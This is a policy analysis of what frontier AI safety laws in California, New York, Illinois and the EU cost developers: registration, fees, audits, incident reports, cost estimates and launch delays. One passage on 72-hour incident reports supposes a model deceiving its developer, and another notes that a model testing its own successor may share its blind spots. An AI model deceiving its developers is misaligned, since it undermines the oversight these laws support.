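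Putting the pledge in the compliance framework would have made little difference, because a developer can openly weaken its framework without advance notice or a regulator's consent. The duty to publish its reasons would have added little burden for Anthropic, which already explained changes to its voluntary policy in public.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, compared with four from September 2023 to May 2025. Some changes added oversight. The 29 April version allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's ordinary management, to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic. A law that made frameworks hard to weaken might also have discouraged the company from adding a commitment like this one, because it could not easily have withdrawn it.

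A company that keeps two documents can limit its legal risk by putting only the commitments it is sure it can keep in the binding one and leaving more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. Critics of SB 53 could cite this as evidence that penalties make companies promise less. Anthropic's stated reason for keeping two documents is that its view of best practice may go beyond the law or differ from it. Both explanations fit what Anthropic did, and the second would apply even without penalties.

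## What New York and Illinois added: registration, fees, faster reports and audits

New York and Illinois both modeled their laws on California's SB 53, so a large developer that already complies with SB 53 has done most of the work for the other two. The added cost comes from the differences. New York requires a more detailed framework. Both states require incident reports within 72 hours, a filing on who owns the company, and payment of a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit starting in 2028.

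### How New York replaced its own law

Assembly member Alex Bores's original RAISE Act bill required large developers to hire outside auditors. An early amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so Governor Hochul did not have to bargain over it.

The text the legislature passed in June 2025 was still stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model if they themselves found that it would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that developers also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A law firm's summary, copied by the grant-listing website Granted AI, puts the maximum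 penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity". According to Mondaq, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

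The amendment replaced the original article with a new one and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The original, stricter text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after signing, so on paper it seems to have applied for about a week, which was too short to cost anyone much.

Accounts from that winter can mislead because some describe the text Hochul signed and others the text she had been promised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the signed text's threshold of $100 million in computing costs, while PYMNTS gives the promised text's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

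| | June 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that spent more than $100 million on computing | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included |
| Harm the law is meant to prevent | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
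| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None |
| Payments toward the regulator's costs | None | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Source | MultiState, Davis Wright Tremaine, PYMNTS, Granted AI | New York State Senate |

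The release ban could have cost a developer the most, since it might have kept a finished model off the market. But the developer would have judged the risk itself, and if it found the model unreasonably dangerous, it would have had other reasons to hold it back. The test records would have been a smaller but more certain expense, because staff would have had to prepare them for every test.

Tech:NYC, a trade group, welcomed the agreed changes on the day Hochul signed the bill. Its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Technology groups had opposed SB 53 until it passed, so they evidently found New York's law tolerable once California's was on the books.

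### A more detailed framework and a shorter deadline

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish a framework covering the same ten subjects as California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" it.

Mondaq treats the two laws' wording as the same, and a regulator might too. If New York enforces the difference, a framework written in general terms for California will not be enough. The extra writing is cheap, but the legal risk is a larger cost, because a company that describes its tests more precisely makes more promises it can be fined for breaking. A company with a general binding framework and a more ambitious voluntary policy, the arrangement Anthropic chose, would have to move some of the detail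 into the binding document.

New York requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. New York also kept California's requirement to alert the police or another authority within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, and Infobae notes that this alert does not replace the 72-hour report.

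New York copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident and its short report, so these reports should be rare and quick to write. Most of the cost is in keeping people on call who can recognize a possible incident, even on a weekend, and reach someone with the authority to report it.

Incidents in which a model deceives its developer will be the hardest to judge within three days. Such an incident counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and engineers may disagree about that for weeks. A cautious company will report the incident before that question is settled.

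Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule that the state accepts. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) wants each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. New York gives developers slightly less control over the schedule than California, where a company can set its own reasonable schedule by writing to the state. A company that prepares a quarterly summary for California can probably send much the same document to both states.

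The New York act is lighter than SB 53 in one respect. It has no section on whistleblowers, so it does not require an anonymous reporting channel or notices to staff.

### Registration and payments to the regulator

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, main address, New York offices and three contacts for officials.

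It must also identify owners. A privately held company lists everyone who owns 5 percent or more, and everyone who has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A private company that raises money often may have to update its statement well before two years are up because it has new investors.

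These filings take lawyers and finance staff a few days. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The state will publish the names of the companies that have filed, creating the first official public list of large frontier developers in New York.

The size of the payments is much less certain. The act requires DFS to charge large developers "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs of administering the law, but does not specify how to calculate the shares. DFS could divide the costs equally, by revenue or by the number of models. The act also sets no budget or upper limit. MultiState points out that neither the earlier versions of the bill nor California's law had such a charge.

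To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the state employs 20 people on this work at $200,000 each, including overheads, for a total of $4 million a year. If four companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for Google. Each new company that registers would lower the bill for the rest.

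The office was still tiny in 2026. Hochul announced the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of DFS, in July (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). It got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and more staff were to follow (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026).

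New York has also set up a testing center at Binghamton University to help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital, which suggests developers will not pay for most of it. The act's reference to "indirect costs" might let DFS charge developers for the center's help with frameworks, but this is a guess.

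Engadget also reported that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can check less than its name implies. Developers do not have to hand over unreleased models or pay staff to support outside testers, so the center costs them little for now.

DFS can change that balance without going back to the legislature. The act lets it write rules and consider further reporting duties, such as requiring developers to provide information after an incident or send their frameworks to the state. A shutdown requirement would be a far bigger change than another report, and Hochul has said that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler.

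### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois lawmakers had proposed outside audits by February 2025, when Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). It would have required a yearly audit and a published risk report at least every 90 days. SB 315 kept the yearly audit but otherwise mostly followed California. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

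Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and several of its duties start in January 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. They must protect employees who report risks, under rules much like California's. Large developers must file a disclosure statement almost identical to New York's, but renew it every year.

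Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of running the law. Each pays a pro rata share of the agency's estimated cost for the year, plus any shortfall from earlier years, so a low estimate in 2027 could raise bills in 2028. As in New York, the law sets no formula for the charge and no limit on it. California does not charge developers.

Transparency reports also appear to begin in 2027, because the Illinois law does not delay them. Illinois adds one small requirement to California's version, which is that large developers must provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. The duty to publish a framework starts in 2028, but a company that complies with SB 53 already has one.

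Illinois's audit requirement is the main new expense. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the law otherwise borrows many of its core duties from them.

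The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

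### What the auditor does and does not check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from transparency to verification. But the audit mostly verifies whether the company complied with the act's section on frameworks and publication.

| The auditor checks | The auditor does not have to check |
|---|---|
| Whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework | Whether the framework is strict enough |
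| Whether it carried out the tests it promised | Whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model |
| Whether its transparency reports and summaries meet the law | Whether a model is safe to release |
| Whether its internal controls work, including whether senior staff have real authority | Whether it met the separate rules on incident reports and whistleblowers |

Because the audit includes a review of internal controls, an auditor could report that the executive responsible for safety has no power to delay a launch, even if the company ran every test on its list. The act also calls for recommendations where a company has departed from the rules. However, the auditor does not have to run its own tests on a model, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to do so.

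These limits confirm the weak-law objection to audits. The audit still has value, because a promise to test is more credible when a qualified outsider has seen the records. It also gives the state a regular way to learn that a company skipped a test, which California lacks.

The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask to see the report, but the audit provisions still let the company keep its redactions. A material failure would probably appear in the published version, and the Attorney General could use it as evidence that the company broke its own framework.

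### What an audit might cost

The act does not set a price for the audit, and no developer had bought an Illinois audit by December 2026. The following estimates use invented but plausible staffing figures. A small audit, with three people working for six weeks at $300 an hour, would cost about $216,000. A large one, with eight people working for twelve weeks at $500 an hour, would cost about $1.9 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is between 0.04 and 0.4 percent of revenue, not counting its own staff's time.

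Three things could raise the price of an audit. Few people understand both auditing and frontier model safety, and the ban on financial interests will exclude some of them. Working on the company's premises without notes or copies is slow. The first audit has no precedent, because "generally accepted auditing standards" for AI safety frameworks barely exist.

Other factors should reduce the cost of audits. The auditor checks records and does not have to judge whether the company took reasonable care. Anthropic's main worry about the audits in SB 1047 was that auditors would have to make that judgment. Signatories of the EU's Code must already check every year whether staff have followed their frameworks, so they should have many of the records an auditor needs. Later audits should also be cheaper than the first.

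California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them, so they add no audit costs of their own. Clear standards could make the Illinois audits easier to buy, but new conditions could also shrink the already small pool of auditors. If California adopted the mandatory independent testing that Newsom recommended in November 2026, developers would face a different and probably larger cost, because testing a model takes computing power and specialist staff as well as a review of documents.

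### What developers had paid for by December 2026

Until the end of 2026, developers' only costs from the two laws were for preparation. In New York that meant setting up access to the portal, collecting ownership records and getting ready to file. National Law Review advised companies to prepare an incident procedure with backup staff, rehearse an incident and keep evidence that they follow their public commitments. Large developers had already done much of this for SB 53 and the EU, so New York's law added only part of the work.

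Companies had less to do for Illinois in 2026. They had to plan for the January filing and decide whether one compliance program could serve all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine described the three laws as "substantially harmonized", so a single program is realistic for most duties.

| When | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2026 | Legal advice, registration work, incident procedures | Legal advice and planning |
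| From 1 January 2027 | Framework, transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports, quarterly summaries, disclosure statement, payments to the regulator | Transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower rules, disclosure statement, fees |
| From 1 January 2028 | No new duty in the act | Framework and yearly audit |

The first Illinois audits may come late in 2028. The framework and audit duties take effect on the same day, so an auditor who began in January would have almost no Illinois compliance record to examine. The act requires a company to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for the first report.

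## How much money compliance takes

No frontier developer seems to have published what it spends complying with these laws. Anthropic called its own safety policy a reasonable burden in 2024 but gave no figure. The figures people quote come from think tanks, government agencies and trade groups, and most are for a draft law, a different kind of AI system or a rule that never took effect.

### The Future Society's estimate for large models

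The most detailed estimate for large general-purpose models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. It put the cost of complying with the EU's rules at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment in a model. The analysis came out in December, just before the final negotiations on the AI Act, so its estimate is based on a draft. The Future Society used Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 text, the strictest version under discussion. That article would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in evaluating their models, write technical documentation and have a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for following the rules.

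The Future Society tried to count only the incremental cost. It left out work companies already did, such as fine-tuning a model to filter harmful speech, and priced three things it thought the article would add. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the calculation is as follows.

- **Internal evaluation, about €644,000.** The company hires five people on top of its existing testers. Three are operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary The Future Society found in Anthropic's job advertisements. They would need three months for a model of 10^24 operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in computing, which makes 5.3 months at 10^26.
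- **External evaluation, about €410,000.** Outside experts work for 30 days at $3,000 a day, or about €83,000. The company's own staff spend about €103,000 worth of time helping them, and the evaluator charges a fixed €30,000. One evaluation therefore costs about €216,000. The Future Society assumed a 90 percent chance that the model would fail the first time and need a second evaluation, so it multiplied this by 1.9.
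- **Documentation, €360,000.** A quality management system accounts for €330,000 of this, and technical documentation for the rest.

Compliance for the largest model costs about €1.41 million in total, or 0.07 percent of the €1.99 billion that The Future Society estimated a developer would have to invest in it.

| Training operations | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation | Total | Investment | Share |
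|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

The staffing assumptions are fairly generous, since they use San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones, and a failure rate of nine evaluations in ten, which few developers would expect. The investment figure is more doubtful, because €1.94 billion of the €1.99 billion is for buying chips and the equipment that connects them. The Future Society argued that the leading developers buy their own chips, since cloud companies often lack large enough clusters, and that capital limits these developers. But a company also uses those chips to train its next model and serve customers, and The Future Society gave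 them no value after the first model.

Compliance takes a much larger share of the budget if the computing power is rented. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) puts the 2023 cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. The same €1.41 million in compliance costs, or about $1.5 million, is 1.5 percent of that. Adding The Future Society's estimate of €41 million for a year of labor to the cost of the run lowers the share to about 1.1 percent. The compliance cost is small by either method, but the headline figure of 0.07 percent depends on counting the cost of a whole cluster toward one model.

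The Future Society called Article 28b an "upper bound" on how heavy the Act's rules for general-purpose models could be. The final Act is lighter in one respect, because its safety duties start at 10^25 operations, while The Future Society had recommended strict rules from 10^24. The 2025 Code of Practice is heavier in other respects, and the 2023 estimate leaves out the costs of its rules on security, governance and incident reports. The estimate also treats compliance as work finished before release, but much of the Code's work continues afterwards.

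If the Code made compliance ten times as expensive, the cost for a model trained with 10^26 operations would be about €14 million. That is 0.7 percent of The Future Society's investment figure, but about 15 percent of the price of renting the computing power. A tenfold increase is probably too high for a company like Anthropic, which had already done most of the expensive testing and security work before the Code. It is more plausible for a developer that had done little of that work.

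The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find that compliance was cheap. It also called its estimates back-of-the-envelope calculations and published its assumptions, so a skeptic can redo the calculations with different ones.

### Where the 17 percent figure comes from

Opponents of the AI Act often cite a far higher figure, 17 percent. It comes from a study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and the consulting firms ICF and Wavestone. The Commission published the study with its proposal for the Act in April 2021. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* presented the number as a share of total AI investment.

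The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, then used the study to predict damage to the whole European economy. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller predicted that the Act would also reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

The CEPS researchers objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, such as software that assesses students. Even for those systems, it applied in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The researchers assumed that 10 percent of all AI systems were high-risk. On that assumption, the rules could add at most 1.7 percent to total AI spending, and a company that already checked its systems for accuracy would pay less than the full 17 percent on its high-risk systems.

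CEPS also disputed Mueller's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The number looked like the sum of two figures from the CEPS study, €330,000 for a new quality management system and €71,400 for a year's maintenance. The €330,000 was the top of a range that started at €193,000, and a company pays it only once.

The disagreement was over whether to count the cost of things companies already did. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the quality management system out of their own estimate because most companies making AI systems already had one, and they thought including it would be misleading. Mueller counted it. He told Tech Monitor that if the Commission was right about companies' existing behavior, there was less need for a law. A Commission spokesperson replied that people's safety and fundamental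 rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Supporters and critics of SB 53 had much the same argument four years later.

The one useful figure for frontier developers in this dispute is the €330,000 for a quality management system, which The Future Society also used. On the Commission's reasoning, a company the size of Google would already have most of such a system. The 17 percent figure doesn't measure frontier developers' costs, because it covers a different set of duties. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites it without that context, as a possible share of "the total expense of an AI system".

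Two more recent estimates also don't isolate the cost to frontier developers. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, estimates that the AI Act as a whole could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article, puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. That company makes a high-risk industrial tool and does not train a frontier model.

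### The hours in a federal reporting rule

The US government once estimated the burden of reporting on frontier models. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed those companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024).

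The rule would have covered any training run above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster above a certain size. Each quarter, a company would have emailed the bureau about the runs and clusters it had or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the security of the training process, who owned the model weights, the results of safety tests and other risks to national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer these and 7 days to answer follow-up questions. After its last covered activity, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. Failure to report could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

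The bureau estimated that all this would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about two and a half full-time employees. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. Fifteen was the bureau's maximum, so 333 is the lowest average its estimates allow. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

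The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also found one estimate in dollars, from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who thought the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage in a California study that Rinehart used, that would pay for roughly 5,700 to 8,100 hours, more than the bureau expected from the entire industry. Wan did not run a frontier developer, so her figure is weak evidence, but the bureau did not explain its own figure.

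Rinehart had other reasons to doubt official numbers. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burden. It found that 76 did not convert the hours into dollars, and the bureau had not done so either. It also found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

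He then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year under the bureau's rule and under two of California's new privacy rules.

| | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule | 333 hours | 280 | 380 | 1,140 |
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 hours | 90–250 | 400–580, with Claude | 400–580, with Grok |

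Rinehart concluded that officials probably underestimate compliance costs. The results for the privacy rules support him better than those for the federal rule, where one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was slightly above it. The chatbots had no access to a company's records. Where their estimates differ by a factor of four, the gap shows how uncertain the cost is, but not which estimate is right. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' answers as a gut check.

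Even the highest answer, 1,140 hours, would cost about $115,000 at the same lawyer's wage and about $344,000 at three times that wage, which is small next to a frontier developer's budget. The rule is a fair guide to the cost of filing reports, since the reports required by California and New York cover similar subjects and also include quarterly filings. But it is a poor guide to the cost of testing, because it would have required companies to report test results, not to run the tests.

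President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, when the rule was still a proposal, so no company filed a quarterly report under it. Developers spent time answering the 2024 survey, but nobody has published how much.

### What California expected to spend

Government budgets offer another check on the cost of compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) examined what the July version of SB 53 would cost the state. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants. The staff would have received and reviewed incident reports, investigated companies, published reports and enforced the law. The department said it could not absorb the cost without extra funding. Another $2.5 million was for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster unrelated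 to developers' duties.

The final law sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead, so the department probably needs fewer people than it expected.

Neither this committee nor the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), which repeated the state's figures in September, estimated what developers would spend. The closest thing in the record is a claim by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They wanted the bill to pass, and they offered no accounts to support the claim. Still, if the state thought eight people could handle every large developer's reports, the companies probably don't need hundreds to write them.

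### A worked example

Suppose a large developer employs 20 to 50 lawyers, evaluators, security engineers and managers full time to meet the European and state laws, at $500,000 each a year, including benefits and overheads. The table compares their total cost with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the heaviest duties in the state laws, and $47 billion, which represents one of the largest developers.

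| | 20 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $10 million | $25 million |
| Share of $500 million | 2% | 5% |
| Share of $47 billion | 0.02% | 0.05% |

Twenty people work about 40,000 hours a year, eight times the federal estimate for the whole industry. The $10 million budgeted for them would also pay for The Future Society's full package of evaluations and documentation for six models a year, each trained with 10^26 operations. The example is therefore on the high side for reports and standard evaluations. The extra money could go toward the Code's security and governance duties, which neither estimate covers. The $10 million does not include computing power for tests, the Illinois audit or state fees, but the audit and fees would probably add only a few million dollars.

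Developers would have spent some of this money without any law. If half of the staff would have been testing models and protecting weights anyway, the incremental cost of regulation is $5 million to $12.5 million. That share could be much higher at a company with a mature safety program.

Comparison with other companies suggests that a 20-person team would be a real burden at the lower end. In 2022, when OpenAI was building GPT-4, it reportedly spent about $89 million on staff and more than $400 million on computing and data, according to figures The Future Society used. A $10 million team would have taken up about 11 percent of that staff budget. O'Keefe and Frazier cite economists who estimated that the average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on all regulatory tasks, which for OpenAI in 2022 would have been about $1.2 million. (The match with The Future Society's 1.34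 percent is a coincidence.)

The largest developers could easily afford a 50-person team, but diverting those people from other work might matter more to them than the money. Few researchers can test whether a model would help build a biological weapon, and they can't improve the company's products while they are writing reports for a regulator. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that this opportunity cost can exceed the direct cost because lost growth compounds. A salary of $500,000 may understate what such a researcher is worth to the company.

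Compliance can cost much more in other industries. About a decade ago, HSBC estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying with rules against financial crime, a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. In nuclear power, quality requirements raise the price of concrete by an estimated 23 percent and of steel by 41 percent. Financial and nuclear regulators approve and inspect what companies do and sometimes require changes, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans. The EU's Code is closer to the stricter model, but its cost would have to be about 470 times the top figure in the worked example to reach a quarter of the revenue of a company that takes in $47 billion.

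### What this means for smaller developers

Most compliance costs are fixed, so they are a heavier burden for small developers. According to The Future Society's figures, when training compute rises from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, the compliance cost less than doubles, from €824,000 to €1.41 million, while the investment in the model grows 33 times.

The state laws deal with this through the revenue threshold. Companies below it have lighter duties, which one or two people could probably handle alongside other work. But the cost rises all at once when a company crosses the threshold. If its revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million and it then has to hire the 20 people in the example, the team costs half of the extra revenue. A company that grows quickly will outgrow the problem within a year or two, but one whose revenue stays near the threshold won't.

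European rules have no revenue threshold. Suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue trains a model using just over 10^25 operations and employs five people to meet the Code, again at $500,000 each. That costs $2.5 million, or 5 percent of revenue, the same share as a 50-person team at a company with ten times the revenue. The Code lets small companies put less detail in their reports, which should reduce the cost somewhat. A startup that can train such a model has usually raised far more from investors than it earns from customers, so measuring the cost against revenue overstates the burden. The cost matters most to companies that have spent their investors' money and need to become profitable.

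O'Keefe and Frazier point out that the price of reaching any fixed number of operations keeps falling, so more startups will face this cost if the EU doesn't change its threshold.

### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, both expect future AI systems to lower these costs by doing much of the work that the rules require. AI models can already search other models for flaws, run standard safety tests and help explain how a model reaches its decisions. More capable ones could also track changes in the law, draft transparency reports, watch for incidents, train employees and answer regulators' questions.

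Some compliance work would stay expensive even with automation. An AI system that works only on a computer cannot guard a data center, and some tests need people to invent attacks and judge whether an answer is dangerous. Automation also cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as an appropriate minimum for most tests. Law professor Paul Ohm expects the cost of compliance to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier, who discuss his essay, expect more of the cost to remain.

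For frontier developers, the work that is left after automation may be the expensive part. Filings and summaries are the easiest documents to automate, but the estimates above suggest that they were never the main cost. It is harder to cut the salaries of specialists who test for weapons risks and engineers who protect the model weights. If a company uses its own model to test that model's successor, the two may also have the same blind spots, so a regulator may want people to check the result, and the company should want that too.

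Whether developers keep the savings from automated testing depends on the law. In Europe, a signatory's tests must be state of the art, so if automation makes testing cheaper, the AI Office may reasonably expect more testing. The company would then spend about the same and get better evidence about its models. Under SB 53, a company that automates a test it promised in its framework can keep the savings.

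O'Keefe and Frazier suggest delaying certain rules until AI can do the work of complying with them, a condition they call an automatability trigger. In their example, a law would restrict the export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify such models for no more than $10,000 per model, with error rates of at most 1 percent. Every regulated company would have to be able to buy the tool on fair terms. Small developers would never have to comply while doing so was expensive, and software companies would have a reason to build the tool.

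None of the laws in force or due to take effect in 2027 has such a trigger, so developers pay today's prices for compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the idea carries a serious risk. Models might learn to help make pathogens before anybody builds a cheap and accurate test for that ability, and the law would then start too late. A malicious developer could also use the test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens. Officials would have to judge whether a tool saves companies money, which O'Keefe and Frazier admit would be difficult.

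Marino and Lane think compliance work will have to be automated, because AI systems change too often for human reviewers to keep up. They propose two linked programs. The Inspector would continuously check whether a system complies with the law, and the Mechanic would repair the data, model or documents until it did. They warn that a false finding of compliance is especially harmful, since nobody would then fix the problem, and that verifying information from outside suppliers is still an unsolved technical problem. Their design targets the detailed product rules for high-risk systems, where a program can look for errors in a dataset. It would be much harder for a program to decide whether a frontier model's remaining risk is acceptable, which is the central judgment in the EU's Code.

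## Whether the laws delayed releases or kept models off a market

A delayed launch could cost a large developer far more than its compliance staff. In an invented example, a new model adds 5 percent to the revenue of a company that takes in $47 billion a year. A delay would cost that company about $6 million a day, or about $180 million over four weeks, compared with $25 million a year for the 50-person compliance team in the earlier example. The loss would be smaller if some customers bought later.

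### Duties that could hold up a launch

None of the frontier laws makes a developer wait for government permission, but some require certain work before launch. In Europe, a signatory of the Code of Practice must judge a model's risks acceptable and report to the AI Office before the model goes on the EU market, according to METR. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* describes these reports as basically the system cards developers already write. The full report can follow an interim version by up to 15 business days, so the paperwork need not delay a launch, but the risk assessment can.

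Outside testing is more likely to cause a delay. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days (four weeks) with a model before release. A developer loses no time if it hands over a nearly finished version while its own staff are still working on the model. Waiting for the final version delays release by up to four weeks, and a 20-day public search for an evaluator would add four more if the company only then started looking. Evaluators' access has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days, so some developers would have to change their schedules. The Code exempts models no more dangerous than an earlier one, but this rarely helps with a major launch because the selling point is usually a large gain in capability.

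The state laws set no testing period, and the transparency report is due by the day of release, so it delays a launch only if it isn't ready. California's law could cause a longer delay indirectly, because a company that has promised in its framework to finish a test before release can no longer quietly skip it to catch up with a competitor.

### Release dates in Europe

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties began, and Europeans got it at the same time as Americans. Simultaneous launches show only that Europe did not wait longer than other markets. CSET thought it unlikely that developers would train different models for different jurisdictions, given the cost. If testing for the EU delayed a model, a company might delay it everywhere, and the release dates would still match.

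Some OpenAI products reached Europe late. The video generator Sora launched in December 2024 without the EU, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, and arrived there at the end of February 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, while still working on access for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are a poor explanation for these delays, because both launches came before the duties began and the Act does not apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

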